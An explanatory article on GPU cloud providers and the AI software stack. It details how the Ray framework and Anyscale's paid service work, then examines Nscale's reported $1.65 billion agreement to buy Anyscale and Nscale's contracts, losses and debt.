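# GPU cloud providers buying AI software companies: Nscale, Anyscale and the deals around them

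## What is a GPU cloud, and what software does an AI job need?

A GPU cloud, or neocloud, is a company whose main business is renting out AI chips and the data centres that house them. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which can do many multiplications at once, and training or running a large AI model is mostly multiplication. Examples include CoreWeave in the United States, Nscale in Britain and Nebius in the Netherlands. Since 2025, some of these companies have also been buying software makers. CoreWeave and IREN made smaller purchases before Nscale agreed in July 2026 to pay a reported $1.65 billion for Anyscale, whose founders created the open-source framework Ray.

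### What a GPU cloud sells

Hyperscalers are the very large general cloud companies, chiefly Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. They rent out GPUs alongside databases, storage, web hosting and business software. Built In's *AI’s Insatiable Compute Demand Has Sparked a Neocloud Gold Rush* defines a neocloud as a provider that leaves out most of those other services and concentrates on GPU clusters, very fast networks and data centres for AI.

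The three hyperscalers hold 65% of the global market for all cloud computing, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), which places CoreWeave among the smaller providers. The hyperscalers' share of AI computing alone is hard to work out because they do not report AI revenue separately. The research firm SemiAnalysis was tracking 209 GPU cloud providers when it published *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (2025), up from 124 a year earlier.

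CoreWeave, one of the largest GPU clouds, ran 43 data centres with more than 850 megawatts of active power at the end of 2025, according to its *Form 10-K*, the annual report for that year. Its revenue grew from $229 million in 2023 to $5.1 billion in 2025, but it still lost $1.2 billion that year. Wheatley (2026) reports in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* that the company had revenue of $3.66 billion and lost $709 million in the third quarter of 2026.

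A GPU cloud rents out servers full of GPUs, which customers use over a network. Many GPU clouds rent these servers as "bare metal", meaning that the customer gets the whole physical machine without the usual software that divides it into virtual ones. IREN, a former bitcoin miner, rents bare-metal servers and also builds custom data centres for larger customers, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI data center operator IREN to acquire Mirantis for $625M* (2026). One of those customers, Microsoft, signed a $9.7 billion contract in November 2025 for 200 megawatts of capacity. Several hyperscalers are likewise both customers and competitors of CoreWeave.

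### Take-or-pay and pay-as-you-go

Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer reserves a fixed amount of capacity for a period of years and pays for it even if the capacity goes unused. CoreWeave earned 98% of its revenue from these commitments in 2025, up from 88% in 2023. The company says initial terms generally run from one to six years and average about five, and customers often pay part of the price in advance. On CoreWeave's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), management said ten customers had each committed to spend at least $1 billion.

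With on-demand (pay-as-you-go) rental, the customer pays by the GPU-hour, or sometimes by the minute or second, and pays separately for storage and network use. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0 Gold* contrasts Nebius's flexible, on-demand service with CoreWeave's long reservations, and recommends Nebius for experiments and for serving models to users, where demand goes up and down.

Whether reserved or on-demand GPUs are cheaper depends on how much of the time the customer uses them. The break-even point is the reserved price divided by the on-demand price. If a reserved hour hypothetically costs $2 and an on-demand hour $3, reserving is cheaper only if the customer uses the GPUs more than two-thirds of the time. Reserving 64 GPUs for a year means paying for 64 × 8,760 = 560,640 GPU-hours. A three-day training run on 64 GPUs uses 4,608 GPU-hours, less than 1% of that total, so a company with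 only one such run should rent by the hour, provided it can find 64 connected GPUs free when it needs them.

A long contract also helps the provider borrow. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) contrasts hyperscalers, which pay for data centres out of operating cash, with GPU clouds, which mostly need outside money. CoreWeave borrows against its customers' signed commitments and increasingly gets funding from the customers themselves. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, told analysts that customer prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia would cover most of its capital needs in 2027, Wheatley reports.

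The headline number for a GPU cloud is therefore often its contracted value, the total that customers have agreed to pay over the life of their contracts. CoreWeave calls this revenue backlog and reported $66.8 billion of it at the end of 2025 in its results. By the third quarter of 2026 it was about $132.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). That is roughly nine years of revenue at that quarter's pace, but the contracts averaged about five years when the company last gave a figure, in its annual report. Much of the money must therefore come from capacity that CoreWeave has not yet switched on, and customers owe it only if the company delivers.

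### The layers of the stack

A rented GPU needs several layers of software running on it to do useful work. The table shows the whole stack from the bottom up. The AI software stack is the part between the chips and the finished product.

| Layer | What it does | Who usually supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Power and buildings | Brings electricity and cooling to the servers | The GPU cloud, often as the tenant of a data-centre developer |
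| Chips and network | Does the arithmetic and carries data between chips | Mostly Nvidia, through server makers; the cloud installs and connects the equipment |
| Provisioning and orchestration | Sets up machines, assigns jobs to them and takes faulty ones out of use | The open-source projects Kubernetes and Slurm, which many clouds run for their customers |
| Distributed computing | Spreads the tasks of one job over many machines and restarts those that fail | Open-source projects such as Ray and Spark, or vendors such as Anyscale |
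| Training frameworks and serving engines | Runs the model efficiently on the chips, either to train it or to answer requests | Open-source projects, chiefly PyTorch for training and vLLM for serving |
| Experiment tracking and evaluation | Records the settings, results and model versions of training runs, and tests the models | Specialist vendors such as Weights and Biases, now part of CoreWeave |
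| Applications | Turns the model's output into something people use | The customer |

Kubernetes and Slurm do overlapping work. Kubernetes comes from web services. It manages containers, which are packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run, and keeps the right number of them running. Slurm comes from supercomputing, where researchers submit a job, request a number of machines and wait in a queue. In *An Open Source Stack for AI Compute* (2025), Anyscale co-founder Robert Nishihara describes Slurm as strongest in training and other work that no user is waiting for, and sees teams moving towards Kubernetes. *AI Factories* (2025) also reports that Kubernetes is now standard for AI work, but finds that it still causes difficulties on supercomputers.

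Many organisations use both Slurm and Kubernetes. *Automated Dynamic AI Inference Scaling on HPC-Infrastructure* (2025) presents a system in which Kubernetes runs the web service that receives users' requests, while Slurm allocates the machines that run the models. CoreWeave sells a product that runs Slurm on Kubernetes. Jua, which builds weather models, says in a testimonial in SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX™ Quotes* that it trains models on Slurm and serves them on Kubernetes.

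The boundary between orchestration and distributed computing is harder to see, and it matters for the Anyscale deal. Nishihara draws it by size, with Kubernetes scheduling entire jobs and Ray scheduling the tasks inside a job. Kubernetes is for engineers who operate clusters, while Ray, PyTorch and vLLM are for people who write Python and build models. Nishihara's company sells a version of Ray, so the central place he gives it is partly a sales pitch, but the division of labour is real.

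### One job on 64 GPUs

Suppose an insurer wants a model that drafts replies to claims. It downloads an open model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and fine-tunes it, or trains it further, on the insurer's past letters. According to Nishihara, Uber similarly fine-tunes models of 7 to 70 billion parameters using Kubernetes, Ray and PyTorch.

The job needs many chips because training takes more memory than one chip has. At two bytes per parameter, the model alone takes up 140 gigabytes. Training all of it with the usual method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 gigabytes, because the computer must also store the corrections to each parameter and a running history of them. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes. Splitting the 1,120 gigabytes across 64 chips puts 17.5 on each, which leaves room for the letters being processed.

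The cloud's provisioning software prepares eight servers with eight GPUs each. An orchestrator, such as Slurm or Kubernetes, reserves all eight servers for this job and starts the program on each. Without it, the insurer's engineers would have to log in to every server and start the program by hand, and a colleague's job might run on the same GPUs.

Ray then starts the worker processes, sends each its share of the letters and monitors them for failures. PyTorch splits the model across the chips and trains it. After each step the chips exchange results over the network, and none can continue until the exchange is finished. One slow connection therefore delays all 64, which is why GPU clouds spend so heavily on networking.

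A GPU fails 30 hours into the job. The orchestrator replaces the faulty machine, but it doesn't track what the job was doing. Ray restarts the lost processes, and training resumes from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. The insurer loses at most 64 GPU-hours of work if it saved a checkpoint every hour, or all 1,920 if it saved none.

A team could run a plain fine-tuning job like this one without Ray. PyTorch's own launcher can restart failed processes, and Slurm can requeue a failed job. A separate layer is more useful in reinforcement learning, where a single job has to generate answers, score them and train on the results, using different software for each step. Nishihara lists five popular open-source frameworks for such work, and all five use Ray.

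The insurer will probably train several versions of its model with different settings. An experiment tracker records which settings and data produced each version and how it scored. Without one, the team has to rely on memory to know what each model file contains. If the tracker also receives data from the machines, it can help the team tell whether a sudden drop in quality came from the training data or a failing chip. CoreWeave advertises this connection between tracker and machines.

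The team then has to serve the version it picked, which fits on four GPUs. vLLM loads the model and processes many users' requests together, which keeps the chips busy. PyTorch could answer requests by itself, but much less efficiently. Roblox, the games company, halved its response times by switching to vLLM from another serving system, according to Nishihara. Kubernetes starts more copies of the model when traffic rises and shuts them down when it falls. The last layer is the insurer's own claims software, which sends the customer's letter to the model and shows the draft to a clerk.

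The insurer now needs only four GPUs, down from 64. If it rented by the hour, it can return the other 60. If it signed a take-or-pay contract, it must keep paying for them, so it needs its orchestrator to schedule other jobs on them.

### Where the GPU cloud's part ended

GPU clouds traditionally supplied the bottom of this stack, which consists of power, buildings, chips, network and storage, with Kubernetes or Slurm on top. SemiAnalysis rates them along the same lines. Its criteria include security, storage, network speed, Slurm and Kubernetes, health checks, reliability and price, but not distributed computing, serving engines or experiment tracking. Some providers did not manage even the orchestration layer well. In its late-2025 review, SemiAnalysis found that clouds renting out chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival, tended to lack detailed monitoring, automatic repair and a working version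 of Slurm for those chips.

Customers were responsible for the higher layers of software. They could assemble these from open-source projects or pay specialists such as Anyscale and Weights and Biases for finished versions. A large AI lab has the engineers to assemble its own, but many other companies find this a burden. The PyTorch Foundation (2025), the non-profit home of PyTorch, vLLM and now Ray, blames hand-built, fragmented systems for wasted computing. The foundation was promoting its own projects as the solution, but the insurer's engineers would probably recognise the problem.

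Hyperscalers took on more of this work themselves. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer Kubernetes as a managed service, which they operate for a fee, and *Usability Evaluation of Cloud for HPC Applications* (2025) tested all three versions. Amazon and Microsoft also sell services that let a customer hand over a container without dealing with the cluster that runs it. Google Cloud worked with Anyscale to add software that runs on top of Kubernetes, building RayTurbo, Anyscale's faster version of Ray, into its Kubernetes service.

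## What does Anyscale sell, and how does Ray work?

Anyscale sells a managed service for running Ray. The service uses the Anyscale Runtime, formerly called RayTurbo. Ray itself is free, and anyone can run it on a laptop, a private cluster or any cloud.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built Ray for reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives scores and learns from them. *Ray* (Moritz, Nishihara and colleagues, 2017) describes the design. Reinforcement learning was then used mostly to play games or control simulated robots. One program had to run simulations, use the current model to choose each action, and train the model on the results in a tight loop. Existing frameworks handled only some of these tasks, so research teams kept writing their own systems to combine them.

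The Berkeley group first tried adding a library to Spark, a framework for processing large data sets. Spark runs tasks in stages and is designed for the tasks in each stage to do the same work and take about the same time. Simulations can take anything from milliseconds to hours, so the group started from scratch.

### Tasks, actors and objects

To use Ray, a programmer writes an ordinary Python function and adds a one-line marker above it. Each call to the function then starts a task, which Ray can run on any machine with room for it. The call immediately returns a "future", a placeholder for a result that doesn't exist yet. The program can pass the future to another task, which Ray will start when the result is ready.

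Suppose the insurer in the earlier example has 10,000 scanned letters to turn into text, and each letter takes four seconds on one processor core. An eight-core machine would take 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes. With Ray, the same loop could use 800 cores across many machines and finish in a little over 50 seconds.

A task keeps nothing in memory once it ends. This is fine for scanned letters, but a task that used a 70-billion-parameter model would have to load 140 gigabytes each time. For such work Ray has actors, processes that stay alive and keep their data between calls. An actor can load a model once and then answer thousands of requests. According to Ray's *Key Concepts*, programmers can specify the CPUs and GPUs that each task or actor needs.

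Ray puts results in an object store. Each machine has its own store, in memory that all its Ray processes can read, so ten processes can share a large table without making ten copies. If a task needs an object from another machine, Ray copies it over first. Programs can't change a stored object, only create a new one, so the copies always match.

### Choosing a machine

Ray has to place tasks very quickly. Moritz and colleagues considered a cluster of 200 machines with 32 cores each, running tasks that last five milliseconds. Each core completes 200 tasks a second, so the cluster needs 200 × 32 × 200 = 1.28 million new tasks every second, which one central scheduler would struggle to handle.

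In their design, each task goes first to a scheduler on the machine that created it, which runs the task there if possible. If that machine has too long a queue or lacks a GPU that the task needs, the task goes to a global scheduler. The global scheduler chooses the suitable machine with the shortest estimated wait:

wait = (tasks in queue × average task time) + (size of inputs stored elsewhere ÷ network speed)

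Suppose a task needs a 10-gigabyte object that is already on machine A, where 40 tasks of 0.1 seconds each are queuing. Machine B is idle, but copying the object there would take ten seconds because the network carries one gigabyte per second. The wait on A is four seconds, so the task goes to A.

Moritz and colleagues ran 1.8 million tasks per second with Ray on 100 machines. Those tasks were empty, so the result shows how fast Ray schedules tasks but is weak evidence of how it performs on real jobs. In another test, tasks with inputs of 10 to 100 megabytes took 10 to 100 times longer when Ray ignored where the data was stored. According to its documentation, Ray still gives priority to machines that already hold a task's large inputs.

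By default, Ray places each task and actor separately. This can stall model training, where no worker can proceed without the others. If two jobs each need 64 GPUs and each gets 32 of the 64 available, both could wait forever. Programs can avoid this with a placement group, which reserves either all the requested resources at once or none of them. Ray's *Placement Groups* documentation lists distributed training as a main use.

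### Recovering from a failure

Ray records which task produced each object and what inputs it used. If a machine failure destroys an object, Ray can rerun the task that produced it, along with any earlier tasks whose results are also missing. This works if the function gives the same output each time and has no side effects, such as sending an email.

Ray's original design also used this method to recover actors, by replaying the calls they had received. In a test, Moritz and colleagues shut down two of ten machines, and Ray rebuilt the 400 lost actors on the other eight. Because the actors had saved checkpoints, Ray had to repeat 500 calls instead of 10,000.

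Current Ray does less for actors automatically. As of 2024, according to Ray's *Actor Fault Tolerance*, it did not restart a crashed actor unless the program asked it to. A restart only ran the actor's start-up code again, so any state the actor had built up since then was lost unless the program had saved it. Tasks get up to three retries by default, but Ray's *Object Fault Tolerance* lists limits on recovery. For example, Ray can't rebuild a lost object if the process that owns it has also died. Models in training are held in actors, so the insurer's engineers still need to write code that saves checkpoints.

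### The libraries

Programmers can build directly on tasks and actors, but Ray also comes with five libraries for common AI work:

- Ray Data reads files from storage and prepares them for a model. It can use cheap CPU machines to decode images while GPUs do the training, so that the expensive chips don't sit waiting. Anyscale describes its job as the last step of preparation before training.
- Ray Train runs a training program on many GPUs. If a worker fails, it replaces the workers and restarts the training function, but progress survives only if the user's code saves and loads checkpoints.
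- Ray Tune runs many versions of a training job with different settings to find the best ones.
- Ray Serve keeps trained models running to answer requests, and can combine several models in one service.
- RLlib contains ready-made reinforcement-learning algorithms. Teams working on language models can instead use one of the newer frameworks built on Ray, such as the five that Nishihara lists.

### Reinforcement learning on 64 GPUs

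Suppose the insurer now wants its model to learn from scores as well as from old letters. For each customer letter, the model will write eight draft replies. A second model will score each draft 1 if it states the policy terms correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Training will then make drafts like the good ones more likely. The insurer might divide its 64 GPUs as follows:

| Job | GPUs | Arrangement | Software that does the computing |
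|---|---|---|---|
| Write drafts | 32 | Eight copies of the model, each on four GPUs | vLLM |
| Score drafts | 8 | Two copies of the scoring model, each on four GPUs | vLLM or PyTorch |
| Update the model | 24 | One copy, split across all 24 GPUs | PyTorch |

Training still takes 1,120 gigabytes, which comes to about 47 on each of the 24 updating GPUs and so fits on H100s. Ray reserves the GPUs and starts the actors for each group. A single Python program then directs the loop:

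1. The program takes 256 customer letters and sends 32 to each of the eight writing actors. vLLM produces eight drafts per letter, 2,048 in all.
2. As each batch of drafts finishes, Ray passes it to a scoring actor. Scoring can start while other actors are still writing.
3. The program compares each draft's score with the average for the same letter. If two of the eight drafts score 1 and six score 0, the average is 0.25. The two good drafts get +0.75 and the others −0.25.
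4. PyTorch adjusts the model's parameters to make drafts with positive numbers more likely and those with negative numbers less likely. The 24 GPUs exchange their calculations directly, without going through Ray.
5. The updating group sends the new parameters, or weights, to the eight writing copies, and the next round begins.

PyTorch and vLLM do all the mathematics in this loop. Ray starts the processes, carries drafts and scores between them, and reports to the program what has finished or failed. Moritz and colleagues designed Ray from the start to work with existing deep-learning frameworks rather than for building neural networks from scratch.

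Sending the weights back is much harder than moving the drafts. The 2,048 drafts take up a few megabytes of text, but eight copies of the weights come to 8 × 140 = 1,120 gigabytes. Ray's normal object store keeps data in a machine's main memory, so data going from one GPU to another has to be copied there on the way. Ray now has an experimental feature that can instead move objects with specialised tools such as NCCL, Nvidia's library for communication between GPUs.

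The groups also spend a lot of time waiting for each other. Suppose writing takes 60 seconds, scoring 10 and updating 30, and each step starts only when the previous one ends. In a 100-second round, the writing GPUs are idle for 40 seconds, the scoring GPUs for 90 and the updating GPUs for 70. That wastes 3,680 of the 6,400 GPU-seconds, or 57.5%. The insurer could have the writing GPUs start the next round while the updating GPUs are still working on the last one. A round would then take about 60 seconds, but the model would learn from drafts written by a slightly older version of itself. Ray makes this overlap easier to program because code can make a call and continue without waiting for the result. The engineers must still decide how out of date the drafts can be before training suffers.

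If a server that writes drafts breaks, the program can start a new copy, load the latest weights and ask for the missing drafts again. But if one of the 24 GPUs that update the weights breaks, all 24 stop, and training has to resume from a checkpoint.

In their own experiments, Moritz and colleagues found that Ray cut the cost of one reinforcement-learning job by a factor of 4.5, compared with a program that needed identical machines throughout. Ray could run the simulations on cheap CPU machines and use GPUs only for training. The model in that test took up only about 350 kilobytes, and the insurer's is 400,000 times larger. Almost all the insurer's work needs GPUs, so the insurer is unlikely to save as much.

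### What is free and what costs money

Everything described so far is available in open-source Ray. Anyscale charges for running Ray and for extra features that the free version lacks.

| | Open-source Ray | Anyscale's paid service |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Ray's core and its libraries | Anyscale's own version, with the same programming commands |
| Clusters | The user sets them up and maintains them | Anyscale manages them |
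| Recovery | Retries, plus checkpoints that the user's code saves | Also resumes data jobs after a whole cluster fails, and training from the exact data sample where it stopped |
| Monitoring | A general dashboard | Extra dashboards for data and training jobs, with tools for finding bottlenecks |
| Help | The open-source community | Anyscale's support staff |

Developers can start a managed cluster in under a minute, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nscale buys AI infrastructure optimization startup Anyscale for reported $1.65B* (2026). The paid version also offers elastic training, in which a job continues with fewer machines when some fail and adds more when they become available. Anyscale can keep training logs for 30 days, so engineers can investigate a failure without paying to keep the GPUs running.

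Code written for Anyscale's service also runs on free Ray, so Anyscale promises customers that they avoid "vendor lock-in." However, customers who leave lose the service's extra recovery and monitoring features, and a team that relies on them would have to build its own or do without.

### How much faster is the paid version?

Nearly all the published measurements come from Anyscale. In *Announcing Anyscale Runtime for Faster, Cheaper and More Resilient AI*, Liaw and Wang (2025) compared the company's runtime with open-source Ray and published instructions for repeating most of the tests.

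| Workload | Test conditions | Open-source Ray | Anyscale Runtime | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a model on stored images | About 10 terabytes, cluster of fixed size | 772 seconds | 431 seconds | 1.8 times faster |
| The same, by cost | Cluster that grows and shrinks with demand | $142 | $23 | 6 times cheaper |
| Preparing data for training | 1 gigabyte to 1 terabyte | Not stated | Not stated | At least 10 times faster |
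| Querying tables | A standard database test (TPC-H Q1), 128 CPUs | About 913 seconds | 99 seconds | 9 times faster |
| Serving recommendations | Simulated users, four GPU copies of the model | 900 requests per second | 6,300 requests per second | 7 times more |
| Analysing live video | Two versions of the task | Not stated | Not stated | About 40% better |

Some of Liaw and Wang's figures are inconsistent. Their summary gives a 2.5-fold gain for querying tables, but their detailed times show a gain of about ninefold. They also report that the image job cost $63 instead of $170 on fixed clusters, which is 2.7 times cheaper. The job's 1.8-fold speedup should make it only 1.8 times cheaper on the same machines, and they don't explain the rest of the saving. They claim "8x more scalable reinforcement learning" without giving any test details.

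Most of the detailed tests involve preparing data or running fairly small models. None covers training or serving a large language model, which are among the main uses of big GPU clusters. The insurer might save a lot on processing its scanned letters but much less on the 64-GPU training job, where PyTorch performs most of the computation.

Anyscale's customers have reported large gains too. Liaw and Wang write that Geotab, which analyses driving data, processes 43 times more video and uses its GPUs four times as efficiently, and that TripAdvisor cut the cost of one kind of data processing by 70%. They don't describe the systems these companies used before, so the gains could come partly from Ray itself, which is free. The Next Web's *Nscale buys Anyscale for about $1.65bn to move up the AI stack* (2026) reports Anyscale's broadest claim, that its platform cuts total costs by up to 90% compared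 with a mix of separate tools, but those savings could also come partly from Ray.

### The company before the sale

Members of the Berkeley team, including Nishihara, Philipp Moritz and Ion Stoica, founded Anyscale in 2019. Stoica had earlier co-founded Databricks, a company built around Spark. According to Komo's *How much has Anyscale raised?*, Anyscale raised $20.6 million in December 2019, in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and $40 million in October 2020.

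In December 2021, Anyscale (2021) announced another $100 million in funding and opened its managed platform to all customers. The round valued the company at $1 billion, its last known private valuation. Anyscale (2022) announced another $99 million from existing investors. These four rounds total about $260 million. Komo gives a total of about $281 million and doesn't explain the difference.

Anyscale had about 200 employees when it agreed to join Nscale. Nscale (2026) names the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, the video-generation company Runway and Bedrock Robotics as Anyscale customers.

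Many more organisations use Ray than pay Anyscale. The Next Web reports 237 million downloads and names the coding-tool maker Cursor and the AI lab xAI as users. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users because automated systems often install the same software repeatedly. Developers have also used Ray to build several leading families of models, which is a better sign of its importance. Anyscale lists Z.ai's GLM, Nvidia's Nemotron, Cursor's Composer and Microsoft's MAI.

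Anyscale has not published its revenue. Its founders wrote that the latest quarter before the sale was their strongest yet, with revenue up more than 70% from the previous quarter. Without a dollar figure, that growth rate doesn't show how large the business is. One quarter is also weak evidence of a trend, since a single large contract can have a big effect on a small company.

### What customers could use instead

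The substitutes for Ray depend on the job. Spark and Dask, another open-source framework, can spread data processing over many machines. Daft competes with Ray Data in preparing images, video and other media. Anyscale has published a benchmark against Daft, but it couldn't obtain the Daft team's data and used 800,000 other images, so the two companies' results are hard to compare.

For plain training, PyTorch's own launcher with Slurm is often enough, as in the insurer's first job. Supercomputer programmers have long used MPI, a standard for sending messages between machines. Moritz and colleagues found Ray up to twice as fast as one version of MPI at combining large amounts of data across 16 machines, but slower with small amounts. Programmers who use MPI also have to handle failures themselves. To serve a single language model, a team can run vLLM on Kubernetes without Ray.

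Ray is harder to replace in reinforcement learning, because a team without it needs another way to start the different groups, pass results between them and handle failures.

Anyscale also competes with Databricks, which sells managed data processing and model training, and with the hyperscalers, which sell managed services for training and serving. A company that only needs to run an existing language model on a large batch of documents can pay per use. Anyscale claims on its *RayTurbo* page that the product is up to six times cheaper for this work than Amazon Bedrock and OpenAI.

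The closest substitute for Anyscale's paid product is free Ray, run by the customer's own engineers. Two engineers at a hypothetical $300,000 each would cost $600,000 a year, which is a much smaller expense relative to the size of the business for a company with 10,000 GPUs than for one with 64. If Anyscale's fees rise with usage, its largest potential customers have the strongest reason to run Ray themselves.

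## What did Nscale agree to buy, and where does the deal stand?

On 30 July 2026, Nscale announced that it had signed a definitive agreement, which is a binding contract, to buy Anyscale. Anyscale remains a separate company until the sale closes. Nscale expected that to happen in the second half of 2026, subject to closing conditions and regulatory approvals. As of 5 December 2026, there was no public report that the sale had closed. Nscale had also not yet gone public, which it had hoped to do before the end of the year.

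### What Nscale gets and what it promised

The purchase covers Anyscale's managed service, its faster version of Ray and its whole team across the United States, Europe and India. It doesn't include ownership of open-source Ray, which Anyscale donated to the PyTorch Foundation in 2025. Nscale said it would join the foundation.

Nscale and Anyscale promised that Anyscale will keep its brand and keep serving existing customers as it does now. They also said customers can still choose where to run their jobs, and will "over time" be able to run Anyscale's software on Nscale's cloud too. If the insurer in the earlier examples runs Anyscale on Amazon's machines, it can stay there, and might later compare Amazon's prices with Nscale's without rewriting its code.

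These promises are fairly general. Nscale didn't say how long Anyscale would keep its brand, or whether customers on other clouds would get new features at the same time and price as customers on Nscale's. The insurer would need to check its own contract with Anyscale for such guarantees.

### How much is Nscale paying?

The companies did not disclose a price, and Reuters' *AI cloud provider Nscale to buy software startup Anyscale* (2026) reports that Nscale declined to give the terms. Bloomberg reported a price of about $1.65 billion, citing one anonymous person familiar with the matter. That figure is plausible, but it is unclear whether it includes payments that depend on employees staying or on the business meeting targets, as prices reported for technology companies sometimes do.

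The table compares the reported price with some other figures for the two companies.

| Compared with | Amount | Reported price in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Nscale's valuation in March 2026 | $14.6 billion | 11% |
| Nscale's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 | $307.5 million | 5.4 times |
| Anyscale's valuation in December 2021 | $1 billion | 1.65 times |
| Anyscale's four known funding rounds | About $260 million | 6.3 times |
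| Anyscale's staff | About 200 people | About $8 million each |

This is probably a very good result for Anyscale's early investors, but a more modest one for those who invested at the $1 billion valuation. A 65% increase over a little more than four and a half years is about 11% a year, and their actual return also depends on how many new shares Anyscale has issued since then and which investors get paid first.

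The price of a software company is usually judged as a multiple of its annual revenue, but Anyscale hasn't published its revenue. Nscale would be paying 33 times revenue if that figure were $50 million, and 16.5 times if it were $100 million.

Growth matters as much as the starting point. Anyscale's revenue grew 70% in its latest quarter. Four quarters at that rate would multiply revenue by about 8.4, so a price of 33 times revenue today would be about 4 times revenue a year later. Very few companies keep up that pace for a year.

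The split of the price between cash and shares is also unclear. An all-cash deal would use up most of the $2 billion that Nscale raised in March. An all-share deal at the March valuation would give Anyscale's owners about 10% of the enlarged company (1.65 ÷ 16.25), and they would depend on the success of a much larger and riskier business than their own.

### From bitcoin mining to AI data centres

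Nscale began as part of Arkon Energy, an Australian company that ran data centres for bitcoin mining. Like AI computing, bitcoin mining needs cheap electricity and buildings full of specialised chips. Arkon spun Nscale out as a separate business, which took its current name in May 2024 (Rijo, 2026, *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*). In May 2026, a reorganisation made a new British company, Nscale Limited, the parent of both the Nscale group and Arkon.

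Nscale's earlier purchases were about buildings and power. In 2024 it bought Kontena, which makes prefabricated modular data centres, and in 2026 it bought American Intelligence and Power (AIP), the company behind a large data-centre project in West Virginia. The Information reported in March that Nscale planned to have 2 gigawatts of computing power running in West Virginia by the first half of 2028, and about 8 gigawatts by 2031. The first stage alone would be more than twice CoreWeave's total active power at the end of 2025. Anyscale's value, by contrast, lies mainly in its software and the people who write it.

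Josh Payne, Nscale's founder and chief executive, said when announcing the Anyscale deal that the company builds and owns "every layer" itself, from power to software. But Nscale leases its Texas site from Ionic Digital, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. The site operates at 240 megawatts, and Microsoft has an option to add 700 megawatts from late 2027.

Investors' valuation of Nscale rose quickly. In September 2025 the company raised $1.1 billion in a round led by Aker, a Norwegian industrial group with large energy holdings. Aker contributed $285 million in cash and land and ended up with a 9.3% stake, according to Bloomberg's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025). If that contribution paid for the whole stake, Nscale was worth about $3.1 billion. Less than six months later, Nscale (2026) announced it had raised another $2 billion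 at a valuation of $14.6 billion, nearly five times that estimate. Aker and the investment firm 8090 Industries led that round. Sheryl Sandberg, Meta's former chief operating officer, and Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, joined Nscale's board.

### Large contracts, small revenue

Most of the business that justifies this valuation has yet to start. On 12 November 2026, Nscale filed an updated prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company had $105.8 billion of active and signed contracts, up from $38 billion at the end of 2025. Only $6.4 billion, or 6%, was in active contracts, presumably those under which Nscale has begun to supply computing. The other 94% depends largely on data centres that Nscale still has to finance, build or fill with chips.

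Nscale's revenue is growing fast from a very low base. It was $33 million in 2025, and the company expects to report $307.5 million for the first nine months of 2026. The first half accounted for $140.6 million of that, which leaves about $167 million for the third quarter. The nine-month figure is preliminary, and Nscale has warned that it could change.

Even so, Nscale is far behind its own plans. Documents that Goldman Sachs prepared for Nscale's fundraising projected revenue of $1.5 billion in 2026 and $30 billion in 2027, assuming the AIP deal went through, The Information reported. To reach the 2026 figure, Nscale would need almost $1.2 billion in the last three months of the year, about seven times its third-quarter revenue. That looks very unlikely, and the 2027 figure looks even harder to reach.

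A comparison with CoreWeave's third-quarter results shows how early Nscale is in its growth:

| | Nscale | CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | About $167 million | $3.66 billion |
| Net loss, third quarter of 2026 | About $670 million | $709 million |
| Contracted value | $105.8 billion | About $132.5 billion |

Nscale reports contracts worth about 80% of CoreWeave's, though the two companies may not count contracts the same way. Its revenue is less than 5% of CoreWeave's, and it lost almost as much money as CoreWeave in the quarter.

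Nscale lost $1.02 billion in the first half of 2026 and $1.69 billion over the first nine months. Rijo reports that in the first half it spent $189.6 million directly on providing its service, or $1.35 for every dollar of revenue, excluding depreciation of chips and buildings. It spent another $51.3 million on products and technology. Together these exceeded revenue by only about $100 million, so around $920 million of the first-half loss came from other expenses and charges. Filling more data centres with paying customers would help with the direct costs, but might not remove the rest of the loss.

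Nscale's debt has risen even faster than its revenue, from $78.9 million at the end of 2025 to $137.4 million at the end of June 2026 and $5.5 billion at the end of September. Two financings probably explain most of the increase. On 31 August, Nscale (2026) announced that it had closed about $3 billion of financing, with investment-grade credit ratings, for data centres in Texas and North Carolina. In September, it closed a $3.36 billion convertible round led by the investment firm Third Point, a little short of the $3.5 billion it wanted, according to *Nscale closed a $3.36B pre-IPO round led by Third Point* (Stanciuc, 2026). Investors can later exchange this financing for shares. When the round closed, Nscale had not yet received part of the money, including $1 billion from Nvidia.

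The Anyscale purchase is a small part of Nscale's financing problem. Nscale's biggest contract, with the AI company Anthropic, is worth up to $44.6 billion over six years, and Nscale must raise at least $30 billion in debt and equity to build the West Virginia campus for it. Anyscale's reported price is about 5.5% of that $30 billion, though any cash Nscale spends on Anyscale can't go toward construction.

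### The delayed share listing

Nscale was already preparing to list its shares when it agreed to buy Anyscale. It had sent the US Securities and Exchange Commission a confidential draft prospectus in February 2026 and revised drafts in May and June. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley advised it on the purchase and are among the lead banks for the share sale. Prospective shareholders would therefore be judging a company that planned to sell software as well as rent out chips.

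Nscale (2026) announced its first public filing on 18 September. It plans to trade on the New York Stock Exchange under the ticker NSCL. The filing did not include the number of shares for sale or the expected price range, which is normal at that stage. Nscale said it would use the money it raised for general corporate purposes, including data-centre projects and technology development.

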